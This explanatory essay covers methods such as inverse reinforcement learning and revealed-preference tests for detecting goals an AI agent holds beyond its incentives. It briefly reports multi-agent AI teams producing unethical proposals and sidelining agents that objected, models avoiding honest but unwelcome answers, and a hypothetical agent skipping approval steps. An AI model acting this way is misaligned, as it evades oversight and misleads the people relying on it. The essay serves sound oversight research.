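# Inferring an AI agent's goal from behavior its incentives do not explain

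## What is a residual, and what would it mean to read a goal from it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its behavior. Revealed preference, an older and related method from economics, infers what people value from what they choose and what they give up to get it. Researchers developed these methods mainly to study people and animals, or to teach machines by example. The methods can now also be applied to AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a series of actions and usually run on a large language model. Companies give work to these agents, and sometimes an agent does something its employer did not want.

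An agent may take an unwanted action because the metric the company scores it on, or the wording of its instructions, favored that action. Or the agent may be pursuing a goal of its own. The difference matters for what to do next, because a company can repair a bad metric, but a goal that the agent brought with it could well remain after the repair and affect what the agent does in its next job.

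The company knows the incentives because it wrote them, so it can predict how an agent that cared about nothing else would behave. The residual is the difference between that prediction and the agent's actual behavior. It is harder to say whether anyone can infer a goal from the residual.

### Twelve tasks where business goals and guidelines pulled apart

An experiment from April 2026 shows how easily an observer could mistake one explanation for the other. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the same model the same job in two setups. In one, a single agent did everything. In the other, which they call an AI Organization, several copies of the model worked toward a common goal, each with its own role and able to message the others.

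Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a consulting proposal, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had formally alleged to be unlawful. One client is a regional bank that wants more customers and higher margins. Countrywide Financial, a real lender, addressed the same problem through discriminatory lending and settled for more than $300 million. The other two tasks were software projects. One was a news recommender, built from data in which misinformation tends to draw more views, and its business score was total article views. The other was a treatment policy for intensive-care patients, some with sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the business score was higher when costs were lower.

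Every result got a business score and an ethics score. Ethics meant following Anthropic's published constitution for Claude in the proposals, and recommending little misinformation or missing few sepsis cases in the software. With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. The differences were large in the consulting tasks, where organizations scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, down from 2.92. Human raters who scored 74 proposals blind found a gap in the same direction.

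With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly vanished in the consulting and sepsis tasks but persisted in full in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap.

The transcripts suggest that the organizations of agents drifted because of how they divided work and handled objections. A manager agent split up the job, and an agent given a narrow piece, such as a financial projection, worked on it without considering the ethics of the whole. Agents who did raise concerns had their emails ignored and were later left off the mailing list. Shen and colleagues compare this with human firms, where misaligned local incentives cause trouble among people who mean well. Their explanation is based on reading transcripts, so it is weaker evidence than the scores, but it explains how the organizations came to differ from the single agents without giving any agent a goal of its own.

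In the news task, if total views are the whole incentive, a team that recommends misinformation is doing what the incentive rewards, so its misconduct leaves little or no residual. In 30 of 50 runs, the single agents built a recommender with hard-coded safeguards, such as a filter against headlines in all capitals, and they got fewer views on average. These better-behaved agents are the ones that depart from the prediction. A residual is behavior that the incentive does not explain, and it may be better or worse than the behavior the incentive rewards.

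### A purchasing agent

A smaller example makes the terms precise. Suppose a company has an AI agent that buys a part every week from one of two suppliers, A or B. The company gives the agent a bonus of 2 points for buying from A and 1 point for buying from B. (For software, a bonus is just a score that its training or instructions direct it to raise.)

The situation the agent faces in a given week, such as the stock level and the open orders, is the *state*. Buying from A and buying from B are the *actions*. A *reward* is a number attached to taking an action in a state, and the bonus is the *incentive reward*, the part of the reward that the company sets and therefore knows. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes how the agent behaves, but not why.

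Actions also have later consequences, so the agent needs a way to weigh future rewards against immediate ones. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the further off they are. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, a reward ten weeks away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The long-run value of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows if the agent chooses well from then on.

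A perfect agent would always take the action with the highest Q. In the example it would buy from A every single week, and one purchase from B would be enough to refute the model. That is too brittle for anything that makes mistakes, so much of the IRL literature assumes noisy choice instead. The usual version is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as follows:

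P(a in s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here s is the state, a is the action, and the sum runs over all actions a′ available in that state. Every action gets some probability, and better actions get more. The number β is the agent's *precision*. The literature often calls it a temperature, which is confusing because a higher β means less noise. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows its choices approach perfect choice.

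If this week's order has no effect on later weeks, the future is worth the same whichever supplier gets the order, so it cancels out of the formula and only the bonuses remain. At β = 1, supplier A gets a weight of e², about 7.39, and supplier B gets e¹, about 2.72. B's share is 2.72 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 27%. With the same bonuses, B's share would be 50% at β = 0 and about 5% at β = 3.

So at β = 1, the incentives predict B in 27% of weeks and A in the other 73%. This prediction is the *baseline policy*, the behavior expected of an agent that cares only about the incentive reward. It depends on both β and the bonuses. It also depends on the observer's assumption that the agent chooses as the formula describes, which may not hold for a language model.

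The purchase records show B in 60% of weeks. The residual is the difference, 33 percentage points toward B. Suppose the records go back far enough that luck is unlikely to explain it.

The company also knows some things about B that do not enter the bonus:

- B delivers faster than A.
- An order from B skips an approval step that an order from A must go through.
- B uses the same software vendor as the agent.
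- B is the incumbent, the supplier the company was already using.

### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior that earns a lot of it. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the reverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the formulation that the field still uses. They asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behavior in a Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a world of states and actions in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken.

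Revealed preference has the same aim as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). According to *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single decisions, while IRL deals with long sequences of them, where an agent may accept a poor outcome now for a better one later. The purchasing example is simple enough to fall under either.

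In the 2000 problem, Ng and Russell's observer must infer the whole reward, but the company already knows part of it, the bonus, and wants to find the rest. The rest is the *residual reward*, which is whatever must be added to the incentive reward to make the predicted behavior match the observed behavior. A short calculation that inverts the Boltzmann formula converts the 33 percentage points into an amount of reward.

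Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for IRL: apprenticeship, where a machine acquires a skill by watching someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimizing. Only the second needs the inferred reward to be the true one. Abbeel and Ng (2004) state in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but that its policy performs close to the expert's as measured by that reward. Much of the practical use of IRL doesn't need the true reward either. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Those better routes are useful even if the model is wrong about individual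 drivers' reasons.

A company that suspects its agent of having its own goal wants to understand the agent's motives. Skalse and Abate stress that the inferred preferences then have to match the real ones as faithfully as possible. Accurately imitating the agent's behavior is no evidence of such a match. One line of code that picks B with probability 0.6 would match the purchasing agent's record as well as any theory of the agent could, but it would contain no goal.

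The copy is not enough because it covers only the conditions under which someone made it. If the company doubles the bonus for A, the one-line copy still buys from B in 60% of weeks, but we have no reason to believe the agent will. Ng and Russell described the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). Arora and Doshi explain that a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while leaving the reward intact.

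Economists have long relied on the same idea. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for years, so there is little history from which to guess what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a group of economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate tax rates the country had never tried. A correctly inferred goal likewise helps predict behavior in conditions not yet observed, and a company needs such predictions when deciding how far to trust an agent in a new role.

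Whether the data can determine such a goal is a question of *identifiability*. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would fix it uniquely, and partially identifiable if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set. Having too few weeks of records is a separate problem. Ng and Russell treated the lack of a unique reward as a key issue in 2000 and called it degeneracy. Their extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any record. Boltzmann choice rules out the zero reward for the purchasing agent, because an agent with that reward would split its orders evenly, but many other rewards remain possible.

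### Goal, competence and beliefs

A residual may not come from a goal, though the discussion so far has assumed that it does. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out that a choice reflects what the agent wants, what it believes, and how well it plans, so an observer who sees only the choice has three unknowns.

The company is looking for a goal, something the agent may value that the bonus leaves out. Even here, the word "goal" needs some care. *The Shadow Self*, a 2026 paper on value misalignment in language model agents, tries to isolate misconduct that comes from an agent's own reasoning and latent values, which requires excluding both outside manipulation and system failure.

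The second unknown is the agent's competence. With current agents, a lack of competence is probably the most common alternative explanation to a goal. If a coding agent deletes files nobody asked it to delete, it may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misread or forgotten its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, notes both possibilities, and its automated classifier is instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. That default gets harder to defend as agents improve, because an agent that handles complicated work well is less likely to have misunderstood a simple request.

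Incompetence can also produce errors that look systematic. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small language model walk through a grid to a target square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its steps in the wrong direction went toward the key. An observer fitting a reward to those steps would naturally conclude that the model values keys. Perhaps it does, in some sense, but it may equally have a habit from other puzzles in which keys matter. Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

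The remaining unknown is what the agent believes. In one of the scenarios that Evans and colleagues studied, a person takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding the donut shop on the shorter route because she knows she would give in. But suppose there is also a noodle shop, and it is closed today. She may have set out for noodles without knowing that, then settled for the café. She would take the same walk in both cases, but with different goals. A purchasing agent's choices could be similarly ambiguous if, for example, it had an out-of-date figure for the bonus on A.

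## Do the agent's choices fit any stable goal?

Before working out which goal explains a residual, an observer can check whether any goal does. Economists have a test for this that uses prices and requires neither the Boltzmann formula nor a value for β.

### What the agent gives up

The purchasing agent earns a bonus of 2 points for an order from A and 1 point for an order from B, so it gives up 1 point each time it buys from B. If it does so deliberately, B's extras (the faster delivery, the skipped approval step and anything else the bonus doesn't reward) must be worth at least 1 point to it.

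Suppose the company then raises the bonus for A to 4 points, and the agent switches to A. An order from B would now have cost 3 points, and the agent declined to pay that, so B's extras are worth at most 3. Writing v for their value:

1 + v ≥ 2 and 1 + v ≤ 4, so 1 ≤ v ≤ 3

The calculation includes no β or other description of noise, so it assumes the agent meant to make both choices. Testing more bonuses for A would narrow the range, but it would never show which of B's extras the agent values.

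The range is measured in bonus points, so it means little if the agent does not care about its bonus. An agent that ignored its bonus would buy from B however many points it lost, and the company would keep raising the lower limit of the range without ever finding an upper one.

The purchase records are harder to interpret, because the agent buys from B in 60% of weeks and from A in the rest, though the price is the same every week. Taken literally, this means B's extras are worth exactly 1 point to the agent, which would be a strange coincidence. More likely, the extras are worth more in some weeks than in others, for instance when stock is low and fast delivery matters, or the agent's choices are partly random. If stock is the reason, the company can sort the weeks by stock level and estimate a range for the extras' value at each level. If the choices are random, it needs a model of the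 randomness, such as Boltzmann choice.

Some records are inconsistent with any fixed value of v. For example, if the agent bought from B at a price of 3 and from A at a price of 1, v would have to be at least 3 and at most 1.

### Afriat's theorem

The same reasoning works for an agent that divides its effort among several things. The economist Paul Samuelson pioneered revealed preference theory in 1938 with consumers' spending in mind, but the budget can also be time. For example, an agent might have 10 hours a week for support tickets and documentation pages, with the time needed per ticket and per page changing from week to week.

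| Week | One ticket takes | One page takes | What the agent did | Hours used | Hours the other week's work would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 tickets, 4 pages | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 4 tickets, 2 pages | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 the agent could have done 4 tickets and 2 pages in 8 hours, with time left for two more tickets, but it did 2 tickets and 4 pages. If it prefers more finished work to less, it must strictly prefer 2 tickets and 4 pages to 4 tickets and 2 pages. In week 2 it could have done 2 tickets and 4 pages in 8 hours, again with time to spare, but it did 4 tickets and 2 pages. By the same reasoning, it must also have the opposite preference, so no stable goal over tickets and pages fits both choices.

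The general rule is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. Let pᵗ be the list of prices in week t (here, hours per item) and xᵗ the bundle the agent chose, so that pᵗ·xᵗ is what the bundle cost. Each choice gives comparisons of two strengths:

- If pᵗ·x ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ, the agent could have had x, so it likes xᵗ at least as much as x.
- If pᵗ·x < pᵗ·xᵗ, it likes xᵗ strictly more, because it could have had x and something extra.

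GARP forbids any cycle of these comparisons in which at least one is strict. A cycle can include choices from many weeks, so an agent may violate GARP even when no two of its choices conflict directly.

The strict comparison depends on the assumption that more is better. *GARP for Kids*, which tests rationality with simple menus, gives an example of a contradiction that follows only under this assumption. Someone picks *a* from a menu that also offers *d*, and *d* contains more than *b*, so they must prefer *a* to *b*. The same person picks *b* from a menu that also offers *c*, and *c* contains more than *a*, so they must also prefer *b* to *a*. These preferences contradict each other, although *a* and *b* were never on the same menu. Without the assumption, an agent that was indifferent between all options would pass every test, just as Ng and Russell's reward of zero is consistent with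 any record.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient. A utility function is a rule that gives every bundle a score. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah state his result in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a record has no forbidden cycle exactly when some continuous utility function that gives more goods a higher score could have produced it. If the agent's record passes, at least one such function makes every choice the best the agent could afford, and if the record fails, none does.

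Afriat's proof also shows how to build one. For each week, find a number Uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ such that, for every pair of weeks,

Uˢ ≤ Uᵗ + λᵗ · pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

Uᵗ is the score of what the agent did in week t, and λᵗ is roughly how much an extra hour was worth that week. Such numbers exist exactly when the record satisfies GARP. The score of any other bundle x is then the smallest value of Uᵗ + λᵗ · pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all weeks.

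The theorem doesn't say which goal the agent has. Suppose that under the same two sets of times the agent had done 6 tickets and 2 pages in week 1, then 2 tickets and 6 pages in week 2. Each bundle would have taken 14 hours in the other week, so there is no cycle and the record passes. Here are three goals that fit it:

- The agent values both kinds of work with diminishing returns, and maximizes the square root of tickets plus the square root of pages.
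- It wants to finish as many items as possible, but avoids doing fewer than 2 of either kind, perhaps because somebody would notice.
- It has the goal that Afriat's construction produces, which is to maximize the smaller of (tickets + 2 × pages) and (2 × tickets + pages).

Suppose a ticket then takes 1 hour and a page takes 4. Counting only whole items, an agent with the first goal does 6 tickets and 1 page, one with the second does 2 of each, and one with the third does 10 tickets and no pages. Two weeks of perfectly consistent behavior do not show which of the three goals the agent has.

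If an agent may misread its options, its choices can leave more of its preferences undetermined. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI that may overlook options on a menu or recommend something that is not on it. They assume only that if one menu contains another, the AI's reading of the larger menu contains its reading of the smaller one. So if the AI picks y from a small menu, it must also see y in any larger menu containing that one, and if it picks x from the larger menu instead, it prefers x to y. Kops and Tsakas prove that if these comparisons contain no cycles, some preference and some interpretation of the menus can explain the AI's choices. In one of their examples with three options, the choices settle the order of two, but the third could come first, last or in between. An agent that never buys from a supplier may dislike it, or may never have read it as an option.

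A failed test can also mislead, because the observer chose the list of goods and may have left out what the agent cares about. In the failing record in the table, the agent always did more of whatever took longer. An agent that wanted to log as many hours as possible on slow work would do this every week, and its goal would be stable. The GARP violation rules out only stable goals that depend on tickets and pages alone.

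### Near misses and easy passes

A single violation, however small, is enough for a record of choices to fail GARP. In 1972 Afriat proposed an index of how badly a record fails, which is now the usual summary. *GARP for Kids* uses a version of it to measure the severity of violations.

To compute the index, we shrink the agent's budgets by a fraction e, so that a bundle counts as rejected only if it would have taken at most e times the hours the agent used. When e is 1, this is the ordinary test. Lowering e first removes the comparisons in which the rejected bundle would have taken nearly as long as the chosen one. The index is the upper limit of the fractions at which no contradiction remains. For the agent in the table, e = 0.9 gives a budget of 9 hours each week, and the rejected bundles would have taken 8, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 they would take exactly the 8 hours allowed,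 so the agent could like both bundles equally and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, which means roughly that the agent behaves like one with a stable goal that wastes up to a fifth of its time.

Breaking the cycle at its weakest point is enough to remove a contradiction. If the agent had done 3.5 tickets and 3 pages in week 2, that bundle would have taken 9.5 of the 10 hours in week 1. The cycle would then break as soon as e drops below 0.95, so the index would be 0.95, even though the agent's other choice would still seem to waste a fifth of its time.

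Even a perfect index is weak evidence of a stable goal if random choices from the same menus would probably pass too. Under the times in the table, there are six ways to fill 10 hours with whole tickets and pages in each week. An agent with no goal that picked among them by rolling a die could produce 36 combinations over the two weeks. Only 4 of these violate GARP, so it would pass 89% of the time. Over ten weeks, five with each set of times, the same agent would fail about 75% of the time.

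Adding weeks does not help if the menus are too similar. If a ticket takes 1 hour and a page 2 every week, any two bundles that fill the 10 hours take the same time, so the agent cannot contradict itself. The same problem arises when budgets differ too much. Suppose week 2 has 40 hours instead of 10. Anything that fills them would take at least 20 hours at week 1's times, so the agent could not have done it in week 1, and no cycle can form. Echenique, Lee and Shum note this loss of power where spending varies a lot relative to prices, which is partly why they study supermarket purchases, where prices change often relative to what people spend.

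An agent that mostly pursues a stable goal but sometimes slips will almost certainly contradict itself in a long enough record. A sensible baseline for its index is the index that an agent choosing at random would get on the same menus.

### Language models that have to do what they choose

Researchers can offer a language model as many sets of options as they like. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) reports choices by twenty models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model saw two options, chose one and then had to carry it out.

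Wang and colleagues ran three experiments. In one, the options were a short and a double-length version of the same job, which was either tedious (sorting words alphabetically) or creative (writing metaphors). Another used 180 questions from Quora and 20 "leisure" questions, which the researchers wrote to match the essays that models produce when told to write about anything. The third offered 180 professional tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark. The researchers cut off answers to these tasks after about 300 tokens (word fragments), but the models did not know that when they chose.

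Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, and a model's favorite category typically beat its least favorite 97% of the time. All twenty models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Models chose the short version more often when the job was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

Wang and colleagues measured consistency by counting cycles in sets of three options, where a model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets. More capable models tended to produce fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Like GARP, this method checks for contradictory choices, but it doesn't use prices or budgets, so it doesn't produce an efficiency index.

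Part of the inconsistency came from the order in which the options appeared. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favored whichever option came first by odds of 257 to 1. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60, and a version based on ranks alone was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. They regard the results for all models as more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. But the cause matters when inferring a goal, because a habit of taking the first option doesn't depend on what the options are.

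Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. This treats training as the incentive and the preferences as behavior it leaves unexplained, but their baseline for what training would explain is informal. They had no access to the models from before assistant training, so they could not test where the preferences came from. The models also faced no penalty for their choices. A model that picks leisure questions 97% of the time has a reliable preference, but it might abandon that preference for a single bonus point.

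### Rankings that did not motivate

Two months earlier, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. Three domains were about lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth was about political policies. From these choices they fitted a separate ranking for each model in each domain, 28 in all. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

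The researchers then gave the models four writing jobs: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promise.

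If the rankings worked as incentives, promising the model a favorite outcome should have improved its writing. Writing produced under that promise won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and job showed a reliable effect. The judges did notice other changes. Writing won 76.8% of the time when the model was told to make a strong effort, and 61.2% when it was told it was "world-class" rather than "skilled".

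One objection is that the models never took the promise seriously. Zhou and Ackerman can partly answer this, because prompts in the same competition that promised a harmful outcome did change the writing. Those texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no outcome at stake, so the models evidently processed the sentence about consequences. But companies train models to avoid harm, so this reaction may be weak evidence of how seriously they took the other promises. Larger gaps between the two outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

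Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and a preference could show in ways other than writing quality. Their result is still relevant to the purchasing agent, whose answers about suppliers might give a perfectly consistent ranking that fails to predict what it would give up bonus points for. Its orders are better evidence, because it gives up a point each time it orders from B.

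### Prices that do not add up

An agent that buys for a company also has to estimate what the company values, and those estimates may be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues described a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels to six models and asked about that person's willingness to pay in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person liked it exactly as much as another.

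A model's valuations should agree with its direct answers about price changes. Suppose a model values one hotel room at $300 and another at $400, and the listed prices are $250 and $330. The first room is worth $50 more than its price and the second $70 more, so the second could cost $20 more before the person stopped preferring it. If the same model's direct answer is that the second room would have to be $10 cheaper for the person to prefer it, the model has reversed its recommendation.

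Ford and colleagues tested whether any single set of dollar values for the items could reproduce a model's average answers. They ran this test on nine groups of questions per model, with fifteen answers to each question. Five models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. For flights and apartments, the error remaining after the best fit was modest, between 1.6% and 6.1% of typical prices. For hotels it was between 18.9% and 44.9%. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the model clearly favored opposite offers under the two ways of asking.

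These numbers are estimates of a described person's tastes, so the failures are not evidence about any goal the model has. They do show how behavior that incentives don't explain could arise without such a goal. If the purchasing agent sometimes values each supplier separately and sometimes compares them directly, it could switch between A and B even if nothing about either supplier has changed. People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether the models do worse than people.

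### Are goals facts about the agent?

Some philosophers doubt that there are any goals to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measuring goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system. They start from a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it is pursuing that goal predicts its behavior well. The standard example is a mouse in a grid that may or may not be looking for cheese.

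In one of their cases, a black hole takes the place of the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way the mouse goes. Wandering at random then looks the same as pursuing the black hole, and whether to call the mouse a black-hole collector depends on how the observer sets up the model. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a careful formalization may handle this case. The difficulty resembles the problem of uninformative menus, and a better experiment might resolve it.

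Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or a piece to claim now and eat later. Each added condition produces another goal, so the observer has to decide how finely to divide goals before measuring anything. They also object that the standard formalism has a single agent acting in an otherwise random world. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, the other cannot tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The same difficulty would arise in the AI organizations that Shen and colleagues studied, where each agent's choices depended on what the others did.

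The reply is that a good fit is useful for predicting behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves describe this as the usual justification for attributing intentions. Economists had already found a way to make such predictions without choosing among goals. Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982) showed how to test choices for consistency, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming any particular form for the utility function.

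An observer can make such a forecast for the agent that did 6 tickets and 2 pages, then 2 tickets and 6 pages. Suppose that next week both kinds of work take 1 hour and the agent has 8 hours. It could repeat either of its earlier bundles. If it did 7 tickets and 1 page instead, it would reveal that it likes this at least as much as 6 tickets and 2 pages. But in week 1 it chose 6 tickets and 2 pages when 7 tickets and 1 page would have taken only 9 of its 10 hours, so it strictly prefers 6 tickets and 2 pages. The same reasoning rules out every split with fewer than 2 tickets or fewer than 2 pages. All three of the goals that fit its record agree with this forecast, as does every other increasing goal that fits, so the observer doesn't need to decide which goal is the real one. If the agent then does 7 tickets and 1 page, the observer learns that no increasing goal fits all of its choices,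 whichever goal they had assumed.

So the skeptical argument does not make goal attribution uninformative, but it limits what we can infer from a good fit. Zhou and Ackerman's rankings predicted more than 90% of new choices of the kind they were derived from, but they did not predict how well the models wrote.

Whether the purchasing agent wants fast delivery or fewer approvals matters only when the two goals lead to different orders, as they would if the company added an approval step for orders from B. The company has a practical reason to care which goal the agent has, because an agent that buys from B to avoid approvals may also avoid other checks on its work.

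## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn a residual into a reward?

Changing the bonus for A showed that B's extras are worth between 1 and 3 points to the purchasing agent. That calculation did not use how often the agent buys from B, but IRL does. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice and a value for β can convert B's 60% share of purchases into a single estimate of what the extras are worth, without changing any bonus.

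### Running the Boltzmann formula backwards

The Boltzmann formula turns the values of actions into probabilities. To go the other way, the observer also needs a value for the situation the agent is in, written V(s). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, where the bonus is proportional to 1/β. Such an agent follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, and the value of its situation is

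V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

For one week of the purchasing agent's work at β = 1, this is ln(7.39 + 2.72), or 2.31. The best supplier is worth 2 points, and the rest comes from the bonus for randomness.

The sum in V(s) is the same as the sum under the line in the Boltzmann formula, so the formula becomes

π(a|s) = exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = (1/β) · ln π(a|s) + V(s). But Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward r(s, a) plus γ · E[V(s′)], where γ is the discount factor and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the situations that may come next. Putting the two together:

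r(s, a) = (1/β) · ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

With enough records, an observer can learn the agent's policy π and how one situation leads to another, but not its value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function of the state, exactly one reward makes π the agent's policy and that function its value function.

The proof has to rule out an agent that has this reward but values its states differently from the V that the observer picked. Cao and colleagues show that the largest gap between the two values in any state is at most γ times itself, and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, both gaps must be zero.

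### Subtracting the baseline

The company can write this equation twice, once for the policy it observes and once for the baseline policy:

total reward = (1/β) · ln π_observed(a|s) + V_observed(s) − γ · E[V_observed(s′)]

incentive reward = (1/β) · ln π_baseline(a|s) + V_baseline(s) − γ · E[V_baseline(s′)]

The residual reward is the total reward minus the incentive reward:

**residual reward = (1/β) · ln(π_observed(a|s) / π_baseline(a|s)) + w(s) − γ · E[w(s′)]**

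Here w(s) is V_observed(s) − V_baseline(s). The company knows the incentives, so it can calculate V_baseline. But V_observed could be any function of the state, so w could be too. The subtraction assumes that both policies have the same β and discount factor and operate in the same environment.

This formula follows from the theorem of Cao and colleagues, but they do not state it. They subtract the logarithms of two policies, but the policies are those of agents with the same reward in different environments. The nearest published version is in *MEReQ* (2024), where a person takes over from a robot with a trained policy whenever the robot does something the person dislikes. Chen, Tang and colleagues write the person's reward as the robot's reward plus a "residual reward", and infer only the second part. If the person and the robot have the same β, the equations in *MEReQ* can be rearranged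 into the formula above.

Their method needs the robot's policy but not the reward behind it. Similarly, a company that could record how an incentive-follower behaves would not need to quantify the incentives.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the theorem for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and whose reward may change from step to step. The same subtraction works at each step, which is useful because much of an AI agent's work is on tasks that end.

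### What 60% is worth

The agent buys from B in 60% of weeks, against a baseline of 26.9% at β = 1. Leaving out the state terms, the formula gives:

- For B, ln(0.6 / 0.269) = 0.802
- For A, ln(0.4 / 0.731) = −0.603

The difference is 1.405 points in favor of B. The state terms do not affect it, because w(s) is the same for both suppliers and this week's order does not affect later weeks. If orders did affect later weeks, some of the 1.405 could come from the value the agent places on the situation an order leads to.

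There is a shorter way to get the same number. Under Boltzmann choice, the logarithm of the odds of buying from B is β times B's advantage in points. The observed odds are 0.6 to 0.4, so B's total advantage is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. The bonus puts B 1 point behind, so the extras must make up that point and add 0.405:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) + 1 = 1.405

The extra point alone would bring B level with A and produce an even split.

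The number's meaning depends on where the agent's randomness comes from. Economists who study sequences of choices usually assume that the agent always takes the best option, but that each option's value includes a random amount that only the agent sees and that changes with each choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the noisy-choice model produce the same behavior if the random amounts follow the usual distribution and the two models' scales match. So no number of purchase records can show whether B's extras are worth 1.405 points every week to an agent that chooses noisily, or an amount that varies around 1.405 to an agent that always takes the best option.

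The formula applies to each state separately, and pooling states can give a misleading answer. Suppose the company has records for 100 weeks. Stock was low in 45 of them, and the agent bought from B every time. In the other 55 weeks it bought from B 15 times, or 27%, as the baseline predicts. B's overall share is still 60%, but in ordinary weeks the extra reward for B is ln(15/40) + 1, or 0.02, so the agent has almost no preference for B beyond its incentives. In low-stock weeks the formula gives an infinite reward, because the agent never bought from A.

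### Two baselines

The baseline so far has been an imaginary agent that starts with no leanings and responds only to the bonus. For a language model, there is another candidate. Developers who train a model with reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, include a penalty of this kind in a general model of reinforcement learning. When it is the only such term, the best policy is

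π(a|s) ∝ π_reference(a|s) · exp(β · (r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]))

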